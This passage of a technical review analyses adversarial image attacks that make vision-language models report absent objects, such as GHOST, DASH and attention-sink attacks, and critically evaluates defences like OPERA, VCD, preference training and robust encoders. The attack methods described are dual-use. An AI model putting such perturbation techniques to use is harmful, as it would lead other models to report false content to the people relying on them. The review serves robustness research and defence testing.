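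In one published example, the original photograph shows a kitchen, and Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers that there is no boat. Given the edited version, it reports the interior of a boat, citing a steering wheel, a sink and cabinets. If the edited picture does look like a boat's cabin, whether it contains a boat depends partly on whether showing the inside of one counts.

### Other models and a reasoning model

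Of the pictures optimised on Qwen2.5-VL that fooled it, 66.5% also fooled GPT-4o. The rates for five other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranged from 58.6% to 72.0%. About 20% of all the original photographs led to a picture that fooled GPT-4o. Only Qwen2.5-VL had to answer no when asked whether the object was in the original photograph, and the published transfer rates don't include a baseline showing how often the other models answered yes for the originals. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

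Yazdan Parast and colleagues take the high transfer rate as a sign that models share weaknesses. But pictures that really contain the object would also transfer, and at an even higher rate. The human votes suggest that there are too few of these pictures to explain the full 66.5%, but they could account for part of it.

GLM-4.1V-Thinking writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In the published examples, this reasoning often mentions the misleading cue, but the model still concludes that the absent object is there. Shown an elephant figurine, the model answered that it wasn't a vase. After the edit, it wavered over whether a sculpture might be a vase before answering yes. In another case, it noted that a person was holding something with the shape and colour of a carrot, questioned whether it was one, and concluded that it was. Nobody counted how often this happened across the full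 set.

The attack on the reasoning model used a penalty on similarity to the object that was 30 times weaker and required a lower probability of "yes", so its 32.4% success rate, the highest of the three, doesn't mean that reasoning makes a model easier to fool. The edited pictures for this model also differed more from the originals than those for the other two. The human study left these pictures out, which makes this success rate the least certain of the three.

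None of the GHOST tests includes a question about a second absent object, so they can't rule out that some edits make a model say yes whatever object it is asked about. The models' explanations are evidence against this, because they refer to a particular thing in the picture.

### Searching for misleading photographs

A tester can avoid the problem of generated scenes by looking for real photographs that already mislead a model. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, did this with ReLAION-5B, an index of billions of images from the web. They searched for 380 kinds of object in two ways. In DASH-LLM, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. DASH-OPT turns each description into a generated picture, then optimises the picture with the loss

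L = −log p("yes") − log(1 − p_det)

where p_det is the detector's confidence that the object is there. The generated pictures serve only as search queries. DASH retrieves the real photographs most similar to each query, keeps those for which the model says yes and the detector finds nothing, and then checks whether similar photographs fool the model too. This last step separates systematic errors from isolated ones.

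The search found more than 950,000 images that misled PaliGemma or one of two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. Some of the associations are easy to guess. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of bare mountainsides, several of them at places named after the bird. It also made stranger associations, reporting leopards in pictures of beads, apples in pictures of colourful rubber boots and sausages in pictures of baobab trees. A tester who chose objects that often appear together, as in POPE, would be unlikely to think of these pairs.

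Augustin and colleagues hand-labelled 3,800 of the images DASH found for PaliGemma and found that 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Yazdan Parast and colleagues conclude that about 87% of DASH's images are free of the object, a share similar to GHOST's. But DASH's labellers could choose "ambiguous", while GHOST's voters had to say yes or no. DASH also rejected any image for which OWLv2's confidence that the object was present exceeded 0.1, while GHOST's threshold was 0.5.

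The GHOST paper's other comparison is less fair. It reports that DASH found 99 misleading images for Qwen2.5-VL among COCO's 118,000 photographs, a success rate of about 0.1%, against GHOST's 29.9%. There are several reasons not to compare these numbers:

- DASH can only find photographs that exist, and COCO has few suitable ones. Augustin and colleagues had already looked up the closest COCO matches for some of their misleading images, and none of the matches fooled the model. They built DASH for a web-scale collection for this reason.
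- The 118,000 is the size of the collection. DASH examines only the photographs that its queries retrieve, which in the original set-up meant 1,000 per object in the first round.
- GHOST may alter a photograph until the model fails, so its success rate measures how easily someone can create an error. DASH's rate on COCO mostly measures how rare such errors are in one collection of everyday photographs.

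Yazdan Parast and colleagues say that they used COCO because the search service for ReLAION-5B was no longer public, and that DASH has a different goal. The comparison still shows that GHOST is more useful to a tester with only a small set of photographs.

GHOST's pictures also transferred better than DASH's to the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which both papers tested. Pictures GHOST made using Qwen2.5-VL fooled it 65.8% of the time, while DASH's photographs fooled it 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the source model and search method. The objects and source models differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that a shape resembling a carrot misleads many models, whereas an association between beads and leopards may be specific to one.

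Augustin and colleagues also compared models that differ in only one component. With PaliGemma's photographs, the rate of false yes answers ranged from 22% to 49% depending on LLaVA-NeXT's language model. Changing the encoder of another model, Prismatic, moved its average rate from 43% to 60%. Both components therefore affect the rate. But in each comparison, the model that made more of these errors also said yes more often when the object was present, so a general tendency to say yes explains some of the difference.

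The wording of the question can also matter. PaliGemma answered yes to an average of 71.6% of its misleading photographs across 11 phrasings, but to only 31% with a phrasing close to one from its training.

Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark called DASH-B from the photographs that fooled two further models, with labels that two people agreed on. Ovis2-8B answers yes for about 5% of absent objects on POPE, but it did so for 55% on DASH-B. The DASH-B figure for GPT-4o-mini was 23%. A model that scores well on POPE can therefore still make many errors on harder photographs, though DASH-B can't estimate how often a model errs on typical ones because it contains only hard cases.

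### Contradicting what a model expects

GHOST and DASH both look for pictures that contain misleading visual evidence. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, instead target the language prior. They ask the model, in text, which objects it would expect in a scene, and then edit the picture to contradict the answer in one of three ways:

- **Abnormal insertion** adds something unexpected, such as a cooking pot in an office, and asks about it. A model that overlooks the pot makes an omission error.
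- **Paired insertion** adds one of two things that usually go together, such as a coffee maker, and asks about the other. A model that reports coffee beans makes an insertion error.
- **Correlated removal** erases an object that the scene strongly suggests and asks whether it is there. Again, a yes is an insertion error.

Wu and colleagues paste the new objects in, and they acknowledge that the result is obviously artificial. This matters less than it would for GHOST, because nobody would mistake a pasted coffee maker for coffee beans.

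The paper reports average success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on COCO photographs, for models such as GPT-4V and Claude 3. The test asks several questions about each picture, some about the positions of objects, and counts a success if any answer is wrong or if two answers conflict. The rates therefore don't measure how often models report absent objects, and even a fairly reliable model will fail at least once if it is asked enough questions.

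In an ablation, Wu and colleagues inserted objects into scenes shown to GPT-4V and varied how well the objects fitted. The overall success rate differed little, at 96.0% for unexpected objects and 93.0% for fitting ones. But the rate of wrong answers about whether the inserted object was there fell from 62.0% to 27.5%. Expectations therefore affect what GPT-4V reports, but the evidence is strongest for omission errors, in which the model misses an object that is present.

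Removing an object adds no misleading shape, so it comes closest to testing whether a model's prior alone can make it see something absent. With existence questions only, removal succeeded in 69.5% of generated scenes on GPT-4V and 92.0% on Claude 3. Causing one hallucination took an average of 3.2 such questions. Some questions also included the model's own description of the picture, which could repeat an earlier mistake. There is also no comparison with unedited scenes.

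Other test-case generators are less specific to the model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, start from known errors, describe each type in words and have DALL-E 3 draw new examples. This produces 1,200 cases, but the generator gets no feedback from the model under test, so it can't target that model's particular weaknesses.

*Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) expands existing test sets with altered images and negated questions. It measures symmetric accuracy, the share of cases in which a model answers both the original question and its negation correctly. A model that answers yes with probability p regardless of the image gets both right with probability p(1 − p), whatever the correct answer is. A model that always answers yes therefore scores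 zero, even on a test where yes is usually correct.

Negated questions would also be a useful addition to GHOST. If an edit has made a model mistake a stem for a knife, the model should answer no when asked whether the picture is free of knives. If the edit has only made the model more likely to say "yes", it will probably answer yes both to that question and to whether the picture contains a knife. The tester would first have to check that the model handles negation correctly, because a model that doesn't will fail for reasons unrelated to the picture.

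### Training on the misleading images

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 generated pictures. Half were GHOST pictures, where the right answer was "no", and half showed the objects, where it was "yes". They generated both halves so that the model couldn't learn to answer "no" to anything that looked artificial.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, random version (higher is better) | 88.7 | 93.2 |
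| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| VQAv2, general questions (higher is better) | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| COCO captions (higher is better) | 72.8 | 71.5 |

The POPE gain is inflated because the reported model was the one with the best POPE score among several trained versions. The training questions also had almost the same wording as POPE's. And the gain may have little to do with hallucination. The POPE scores from Xu and colleagues imply that Qwen2.5-VL wrongly answers yes for only about 1% of absent objects in POPE's random version. If the rate was similar here, removing every false yes would have added about half a point, and most of the 4.5-point gain would have come from recognising more objects that are present.

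The CHAIR_S result is a drop from 38 to 29 captions with a hallucinated object, out of 1,000. If the two sets of captions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the difference. Yazdan Parast and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They did not run GHOST again on the fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training makes new edits harder to find.

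DASH's fine-tuning experiment used real photographs and a more relevant test. Training PaliGemma on DASH's misleading images raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%, although none of the benchmark's images were in the training set. Accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and captioning and general question answering also got slightly worse. Xu and colleagues had less success training on hand-collected pairs of real photographs, in which one photograph caused hallucination and the other didn't. They attribute the poor results to the many irrelevant differences within each pair.

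Edited images can reduce such differences. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, a 2026 paper, uses 25,000 COCO pictures that a diffusion model edited to contradict their captions. It compares them with the originals to find directions in the multimodal model's features that are associated with hallucination, and removes those directions.

Liu and colleagues report the largest improvement. Adding 1,800 expanded cases to 200 ordinary training cases raised LLaVA-1.5's symmetric accuracy on POPE from 0.180 to 0.711. But both the expanded cases and the test behind this score include negated questions. Much of the gain could come from learning to answer those, which would not help a model tell a banana stem from a knife.

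## Whether hallucination reduction holds up under attack

Most evidence that a method reduces hallucination, including the result of fine-tuning on GHOST's pictures, comes from tests on unaltered pictures. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* tested robustness with random noise, a much milder test than an attack. *Mirage in the Eyes* ran its attention-sink attack on models protected by five existing methods.

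### Five methods and the causes they address

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*, try to prevent attention sinks. Their method, OPERA, is a form of beam search that watches how strongly the most recent generated tokens attend to one another. For each token c in that window, it multiplies the weights that c receives from itself and from every token after it, and keeps the largest product:

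φ = max over c of Π σ · a(i, c)

Here a(i, c) is the weight that token i gives to token c, and σ scales the weights up because they are small. A sink has a large product because all the later tokens attend to it. OPERA subtracts a multiple of φ from the scores of an answer's possible next tokens, so beam search tends to drop answers that have developed a sink. However, a sink becomes visible only after several more tokens, and the model may already have hallucinated by then. So if the same token keeps the largest product for several steps, OPERA goes back to it and chooses a different continuation.

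VCD, from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, addresses the language prior. It runs the model on the picture x and on a heavily noised copy x′. The noised copy shows little, so the model's output for it should mostly reflect what the model expects. VCD then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

VCD score = (1 + α) · ℓ(x) − α · ℓ(x′)

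where ℓ is the token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, and α is 1 by default. If "surfboard" scores as well without a clear picture as with one, it gains nothing from the contrast, while words that depend on the picture move up. VCD also discards any token whose probability, given the picture x, is less than a tenth of the likeliest token's.

The other three methods involve additional training. *Less is More* (2024) deals with training descriptions that contain more detail than a model can detect, and fine-tunes the model to end its answers before it starts adding false details. LRV-Instruction adds negative examples to training sets that contain only positive answers, to teach the model to recognise instructions that don't fit the picture. LURE, the correction method by Zhou and colleagues, trains a second vision-language model to find and rewrite likely hallucinations.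 Like Woodpecker and LogicCheckGPT, it works on a finished answer.

### Rates and increases under attack

The table gives the percentage of sentences that GPT-4 judged hallucinated. The attack's perturbation budget is 8/255. For each model, the table includes three results without any hallucination-reduction method, because the choice of decoding strongly affects the rate.

| Model and method | Original images | Attacked images | Increase |
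|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none, beam search | 59.62 | 65.07 | 5.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5, none, greedy | 45.17 | 53.04 | 7.87 |
| LLaVA-1.5, none, nucleus sampling | 48.03 | 55.67 | 7.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 50.27 | 55.86 | 5.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 51.38 | 62.42 | 11.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Less is More | 43.74 | 52.77 | 9.03 |
| MiniGPT-4, none, beam search | 58.13 | 64.59 | 6.46 |
| MiniGPT-4, none, greedy | 54.42 | 57.38 | 2.96 |
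| MiniGPT-4, none, nucleus sampling | 54.00 | 61.27 | 7.27 |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 43.71 | 59.03 | 15.32 |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 67.19 | 71.43 | 4.24 |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 48.57 | 59.97 | 11.40 |

Under attack, five of the six protected models still hallucinated less than their unprotected counterparts did in the paper's main results, which use beam search. The exception was MiniGPT-4 with LRV-Instruction, which was already worse than the unprotected model on the original images. This may be because LRV-Instruction teaches a model to reject false instructions, while this test only asks for a description.

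The mitigation methods look less effective when judged by how much the attack increased hallucination rates. The attack added 5.45 points to LLaVA-1.5's rate without protection, but 9.03 points with Less is More and 11.04 with VCD. On MiniGPT-4, it added 6.46 points without protection, 11.40 with LURE and 15.32 with OPERA.

Both readings are correct, and a simple sum connects them:

benefit under attack = benefit on original images − (increase with the method − increase without it)

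VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate by 8.24 points on the original images but by only 2.65 points on the attacked ones, because the attack raised the rate by 5.59 points more with VCD than without it. Under attack, LURE kept about half of its reduction and Less is More kept about three quarters. OPERA kept nearly all of its reduction on LLaVA-1.5 (9.35 points before the attack and 9.21 after) but only 5.56 of 14.42 points on MiniGPT-4.

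The hallucination rate under attack helps users decide whether to turn a method on, but judging whether it is a defence requires knowing how much the attack raises that rate. OPERA lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate as much on attacked images as on ordinary ones, so it remained useful, but the attack raised the rate just as much with OPERA as without it.

*Mirage in the Eyes* concludes that its attack broke every method and brought hallucination back to the level of an undefended model. If that level is measured under attack, only LRV-Instruction reached it, and it was already above that level before the attack. If the level is measured on original images, VCD, LURE and OPERA on MiniGPT-4 reached it too. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA and Less is More stayed below even that level, by 3.76 and 6.85 points.

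The share of hallucinated words supports the claim even less on LLaVA-1.5. The undefended model's share was 71.68% on original images, and no protected version exceeded 64.95% under attack. The paper's example, LRV-Instruction, reached 75.54% under attack, but its share was already 70.82% without one.

### The choice of baseline

These comparisons all use beam search for the unprotected model. That baseline suits OPERA, which is itself a form of beam search, but probably not VCD. *Mirage in the Eyes* reports running each method with its official code and default settings, and by default VCD picks tokens at random according to their adjusted probabilities. Compared with nucleus sampling, which is closer to this, VCD's rate was 3.35 points higher on original images and 6.75 points higher on attacked ones, so there was no benefit for the attack to remove.

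The paper doesn't give the decoding method for Less is More. If it was greedy decoding, the benefit on LLaVA-1.5 was 1.43 points before the attack and 0.27 after. If it was beam search, the benefit was 15.88 points before and 12.30 after.

Other results help to judge which baseline is more realistic. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for many methods on LLaVA-1.5 with unaltered COCO images. OPERA reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 50.6% to 47.8%, VCD to 48.6%, and a method labelled EOS, presumably Less is More, to 36.8%. OPERA and VCD also slightly increased the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated. Much of their apparent benefit may therefore come from comparing them with a poor beam-search result, while the benefit of Less is More is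 probably real.

Plain greedy decoding was also hard to beat under attack. With greedy decoding alone, LLaVA-1.5 had a rate of 53.04%, lower than with OPERA or VCD and almost the same as with Less is More. MiniGPT-4's rate was 57.38%, lower than with any of the three methods tested on it. A tester should try greedy decoding before calling a more complicated method robust.

### How certain the larger increases are

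The attack raised the rate for all six combinations of model and method at all three budgets, so none of the methods blocked it. The evidence that some methods make the damage worse is weaker. The results with random noise suggested that a single change in these rates varies by about 2.2 points through chance, in which case the difference between two independent changes would vary by about 3.1 points. OPERA's extra increase of 8.86 points on MiniGPT-4 is nearly three times that amount, but the extra increases for VCD, LURE and Less is More are all less than twice that amount.

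Even the OPERA result is odd, because most of the increase came at the smallest budget. On MiniGPT-4, the rate with OPERA rose from 43.71% to 57.09% at a budget of only 2/255, then stayed between 59% and 61% at the larger budgets. LURE's rate similarly rose by 9.64 points at 2/255 and by only 1.76 more up to 8/255. By contrast, the rates with VCD and Less is More rose by about 3 points at the smallest budget and by 9 to 11 points as the budget grew.

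A strong attack could reach its full effect at 2/255. The same pattern would also appear if the rate on the original images happened to be unusually low, since all three increases are measured from it, or if almost any change to the pixels disrupted the method. Testing random noise at 2/255 would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports noise results only for unprotected models.

The paper also doesn't report how long the protected models' answers were, although it reports length in its main tests. This matters most for Less is More, which works by shortening answers. On unaltered images, its result doesn't seem to come from answers that say very little. In the comparison by Compagnoni and colleagues, the EOS method reduced the share of annotated objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned only from 51.7% to 49.1%. There is no corresponding figure for attacked images.

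*Mirage in the Eyes* also tried cutting answers off before an attention sink, which degraded them much more. Under attack at 8/255, this lowered InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated words from 78.12% for full answers to 69.99%, but MiniGPT-4 did not benefit (59.87% against 59.42%). The paper reports that early stopping cut length by 45.36% and quality by 63.67%, but its table shows that these are the shares that remained on InstructBLIP, so the actual cuts were about 55% and 36%.

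### Whether the attacker targeted the protected model

*Mirage in the Eyes* does not say whether it optimised the images on the protected models or on the original ones. Its abstract calls the protected models black-box, which suggests, though not conclusively, that the attack did not use the details of each protection method.

Attack images optimised against the original model test each method differently. Less is More and LRV-Instruction change the model's weights, so these images test whether the attack transfers to the new weights. OPERA and VCD leave the weights unchanged, so an attack on the original model already uses the right gradients. But an attacker who knew about OPERA could add its penalty to the loss and look for images that cause hallucination without a visible attention sink. LURE adds a second model, which the attacker could include in the optimisation.

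An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If these attacks were not adaptive, an attacker who knew the defence could probably cause larger increases than those in the table, and the benefits that remained under attack are less secure than they look.

### How a method can strengthen an attack

The results for OPERA and VCD suggest two different weaknesses. OPERA's window contains only generated tokens, so it cannot detect changes to the visual tokens. *Mirage in the Eyes* suggests that OPERA failed because it targets naturally occurring sinks, not ones an attacker has created. The LLaVA-1.5 result fits better with the earlier suggestion that the attack also works through the visual tokens. If sinks were the main route, penalising them should have reduced the attack's effect, yet the attack caused an increase of 5.59 points with OPERA and 5.45 without it.

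VCD could make an attack stronger. Suppose a perturbation raises the logit of "knife" by an amount a, and a share r of that rise survives when VCD adds its noise to the attacked picture. The rise in the VCD score is then

(1 + α)a − αra = [1 + α(1 − r)]a

With α at 1, the rise is still a if the perturbation survives the noise completely, and 2a if the noise removes it. VCD treats whatever disappears under noise as genuine visual evidence, and a small perturbation is the sort of detail that disappears. The rule that discards unlikely tokens doesn't help either, because it uses probabilities from the attacked picture.

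The increase with VCD was about twice that with unprotected beam search, which is consistent with this calculation, but only 1.4 times that with nucleus sampling. Nobody seems to have measured r. A tester with access to the model's logits could measure it by comparing the false object's logit on the original and attacked pictures, each with and without VCD's noise.

The problem may extend beyond VCD. Many methods try to reduce hallucination by giving the visual evidence e more weight relative to the expectation p, which means a larger w in the simple model from the previous sections, s = p + w · e. This should help against attacks that weaken the evidence. But if an attack makes e point to a false object, a larger w makes the false report more likely.

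VCD also seems to increase insertion errors when there is no attack. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. On POPE's random version with COCO images, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% and the share of yes answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, which implies that the false-yes rate rose from about 2% to 8%. On the adversarial version with images from another dataset, GQA, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0% and the implied false-yes rate rose from 23% to 35%.

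Contrastive methods subtract the model's output for a noised picture from its output for the original. According to Yin and colleagues, the model mostly answers no for the noised picture, so the subtraction pushes the final answer towards yes. This improves accuracy if the model was missing many real objects and reduces it if the model already said yes too often. Telling the model to answer yes whenever possible produced similar gains.

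They explain the gains under random sampling differently. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a phone that was not in the picture, and gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Ordinary sampling would be wrong 8.8% of the time. VCD's cut-off removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no". The cut-off alone accounted for nearly all of VCD's improvement under sampling. Neither effect would protect a model when an altered picture has made "yes" the more likely answer.

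### Preference training

Preference training usually reduces ordinary hallucination more than decoding methods do. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question about a picture, one with fewer hallucinations than the other, and train the model to favour the better one. The usual technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO). With y⁺ for the better answer, y⁻ for the worse one, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss for one pair is

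L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the original.

The methods differ mainly in where the pairs come from and what they add to this loss. RLHF-V uses people's corrections of hallucinated descriptions. HA-DPO adds an ordinary language-modelling loss, and mDPO adds a preference between images. Compagnoni and colleagues have the model write two answers, then use an object detector to find which has the smaller share of invented objects. With about 70,000 such pairs, they lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object from 50.6% to 14.4%. In a separate test, the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned fell from 51.7% to 46.6%.

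*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) also compares images, training a model to give a correct description a higher probability with the real picture than with a noised copy. It adds training at the level of whole answers, changed segments and single tokens. Training on 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V cut the share of hallucinated responses on one benchmark by 65% for LLaVA-1.6 and 71% for Muffin, another open model.

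A brief search found no attack tests of the preference-training methods RLHF-V, HA-DPO, mDPO or CHiP. *AdPO* (2025) uses preference optimisation specifically to defend against adversarial images, not to reduce ordinary hallucination, so it can't show whether the usual preference training has any effect on attacks.

A model that has learned to doubt likely but absent objects may need a stronger perturbation before it reports one. But the training pairs for these methods come from genuine pictures, so the loss doesn't teach the model to ignore false features. The noise in CHiP's pictures removes evidence without adding misleading evidence. CHiP and mDPO also teach the model to depend more on the image, which might make it more responsive to an altered one.

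Improvements on ordinary images don't always mean fewer false objects either. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method called C3PO to train several models that reason before answering. C3PO shortens the reasoning and then applies preference training to it, which reduced hallucination in descriptions and raised POPE accuracy. But on POPE's adversarial version, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the false-yes rate rose slightly in all three models in the main results: from 2.8% to 3.4% for MM-Eureka, 3.0% to 4.1% for MM-R1 and 2.2% to 3.4% for ThinkLite. The accuracy gains came from recognising more of the objects that were present.

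The same study reports that older preference methods sometimes made reasoning models hallucinate more, but the evidence is weak. In its clearest example, one such method, RLAIF-V, raised the share of R1-Onevision's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 36.7% to 39.0%, a difference of only seven descriptions out of 300.

### Visual chain-of-thought

A model can also try to look more carefully by editing or cropping the picture as it reasons, a method called visual chain-of-thought. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested a version that predicts a box around the most relevant region, crops it, and answers from both the crop and the full picture. They used two models, four sets of questions about birds, receipts, documents and captioned photographs, and 12 kinds of perturbation. Eight were everyday distortions such as blur, and four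 were white-box attacks on the image encoder.

They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on original images − accuracy on perturbed images) / accuracy on original images

Perturbing the images reduced accuracy by an average of 26.3% with visual chain-of-thought and 18.6% without it. Accuracy on the perturbed images was still higher with visual chain-of-thought in 79 of 96 comparisons. As with the methods in *Mirage in the Eyes*, the system that performed better before the attack lost more but usually still performed better afterward.

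Under attack, the accuracy advantage of visual chain-of-thought shrank from almost 16 percentage points to about 5. Across the four attacks, both models and all four datasets, average accuracy fell from 49.6% to 31.3% with visual chain-of-thought and from 33.9% to 26.2% without it. These averages come from the paper's accuracy figures rather than its table of drops, which lists three accuracy gains as losses.

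Xu and colleagues attribute the fragility to the extra step. If a perturbation makes the model draw its box in the wrong place, the crop shows the wrong part of the image, and the error carries over into the answer. Accuracy fell more where the boxes became less accurate. Adding crops from a separate detector, Grounding DINO, raised accuracy by about 6 points on average, which supports this explanation, although extra views of the image might also help for other reasons.

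The untargeted attacks only pushed the encoder's features away from those of the original picture, and the study measured how often answers were correct, without counting hallucinations. A wrong total read from a receipt might be invented, misread or taken from another line. The study is therefore good evidence that visual chain-of-thought is fragile, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could exploit that fragility to make a model report an absent object.

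Written reasoning could pass errors on to the final answer in a similar way. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, reasoning models gave less attention to visual tokens than the model without reasoning did, and most answers that followed hallucinated reasoning also contained hallucinations. The study did not test attacks, but an attacker who can plant a false object early in the reasoning may not need to influence the final answer directly.

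### An experiment to isolate the effect of training

None of these results isolates the effect of training to reduce hallucination on a model's resistance to attack. A fair test would compare one base model with versions of it that differ only in their training. Fu and colleagues already trained DPO and CHiP versions of the same models on the same data. Compagnoni and colleagues have released their trained models, and their results cover three strengths of preference training on LLaVA-1.5. If training affects resistance, resistance should change steadily as the training gets stronger.

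The comparison also needs a version fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone, with the same pictures and number of steps. Otherwise, a difference might be due to extra training of any kind. Repeating each kind of training with several random seeds would show how much models trained the same way vary. The decoding method, prompt and token limit should be the same throughout.

Each model should then receive the same photographs in several forms:

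- the original picture;
- the picture with random noise at the attack's full budget;
- an attacked picture optimised on the base model;
- an attacked picture optimised on the model under test, with the same number of steps and restarts.

If the trained model resists pictures made to attack the base model but not those made to attack itself, training has only made transfer harder. If it resists both, training has probably made it more robust, at least to that attack. An attack on the encoder alone would also be worth including. If the encoder's weights are identical in all versions of the model, each version receives the same false features, and any difference between them must arise later in the model.

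The attack should target a chosen absent object, with the usual control questions about other absent objects and a description scored for coverage as well as false reports. With T for the trained model's rate of false reports and B for the base model's, the effect of training on the attack is

D = (T_attack − T_noise) − (B_attack − B_noise)

A negative D means the attack adds fewer false reports after training than before. But D also depends on the starting rates, especially when training has made hallucination rare. Suppose an attack raises the log-odds of a false report by 0.5 in both models. A rate of 50.6% would rise by about 12 points and a rate of 14.4% by about 7, although the attack is equally strong by this measure. The tester should therefore report the final rates and the change in log-odds alongside D.

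The samples would have to be larger than those in most of the studies above. For a yes/no outcome, each picture contributes a whole number from −2 to 2 to D. If those numbers had a standard deviation of 0.7, 1,000 pictures would give a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as OPERA's extra 8.86 points on MiniGPT-4, but not one as small as the extra 3.58 points for Less is More. Just distinguishing the smaller effect from zero would take at least 1,500 pictures.

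## Using adversarial perturbations to train or correct a model

It is still unknown whether training against hallucination makes a model harder to attack. There is more evidence on whether a model that resists altered pictures also hallucinates less on ordinary ones, and so far it mostly doesn't. Developers usually get this resistance from a robust image encoder, which is trained on adversarial images so that small perturbations change its output less. LLaVA makes more mistakes about unaltered photographs with such an encoder than with standard CLIP. Some robust encoders make it miss objects and others make it invent them, but the usual F1 scores don't distinguish between these errors.

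### How TeCoA and FARE train an encoder

Adversarial training has two alternating steps. The first searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to the current encoder, and the second adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that damage. TeCoA, an early method for CLIP, measures damage by classification. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its vector φ(x) with the text vector ψ(t_k) of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class k. If f_k(z) = cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k)) and y is the correct class, TeCoA trains the encoder to minimise

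max over z of −log( exp f_y(z) / Σ_k exp f_k(z) )

where z can be any picture within the perturbation budget of x.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems. TeCoA's loss involves only the class names of ImageNet, so training can distort the features of everything else. It also uses cosines, which ignore the length of a vector, while LLaVA's projector receives vectors whose length matters. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. With φ₀ for the original encoder, it minimises

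max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The features of every picture near x must therefore stay close to CLIP's original features for x. Because z can be x itself, a low loss also keeps the features of unaltered pictures close to the original ones, so a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest. The paper proves that the cosine similarity between a picture and any text then changes by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ divided by the length of the longer of the two picture vectors.

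FARE training makes two passes through ImageNet with ten attack steps per image. This takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally, and the resulting model needs no extra compute to answer each question. But FARE's training target is CLIP's own output, so if CLIP's features for an ordinary photograph indicate an object that isn't there, FARE learns to preserve that error, and nothing in the objective would reduce hallucination on ordinary images.

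### What the POPE scores hide

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE with unaltered images. Mean F1 was 84.5 with standard CLIP. With encoders trained at a budget of 2/255, it was 80.8 for FARE and 75.9 for TeCoA, and at 4/255 it was 76.3 for FARE and 72.2 for TeCoA. They conclude that TeCoA makes LLaVA hallucinate much more than FARE does, but F1 alone can't establish that.

A later study makes it possible to separate insertion errors from omission errors. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5 around several robust encoders and tabulated POPE accuracy as well as F1 for most of them. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, F1 and the accuracy A together determine both rates:

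share of present objects recognised = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

false-yes rate = share recognised + 1 − 2A

The table gives the results of these formulas on POPE's adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture. Sim-CLIP is a relative of FARE that also keeps the encoder close to the original CLIP. The AdvXL encoders come from adversarial training at a much larger scale. TextVQA tests whether a model can read text in unaltered photographs. The last column gives caption quality under a strong white-box attack at 8/255, measured by CIDEr, which compares the model's captions with human-written ones.

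| Encoder | Mean POPE F1 | Present objects recognised | False-yes rate | TextVQA accuracy | CIDEr under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 86.35 | 80.0% | 8.4% | 42.9% | 1.1 |
| FARE | 77.06 | 65.7% | 8.6% | 31.0% | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 74.33 | 62.1% | 8.9% | 24.9% | 11.2 |
| AdvXL-H | 81.98 | 77.5% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 32.9 |
| AdvXL-G | 82.44 | 78.1% | 17.8% | 22.6% | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 83.42 | at least 74% | at least 9% | 39.0% | 41.6 |
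| AdvXLCLIP-L, further adversarial training | 84.80 | at least 77% | at least 12% | 36.3% | 43.5 |

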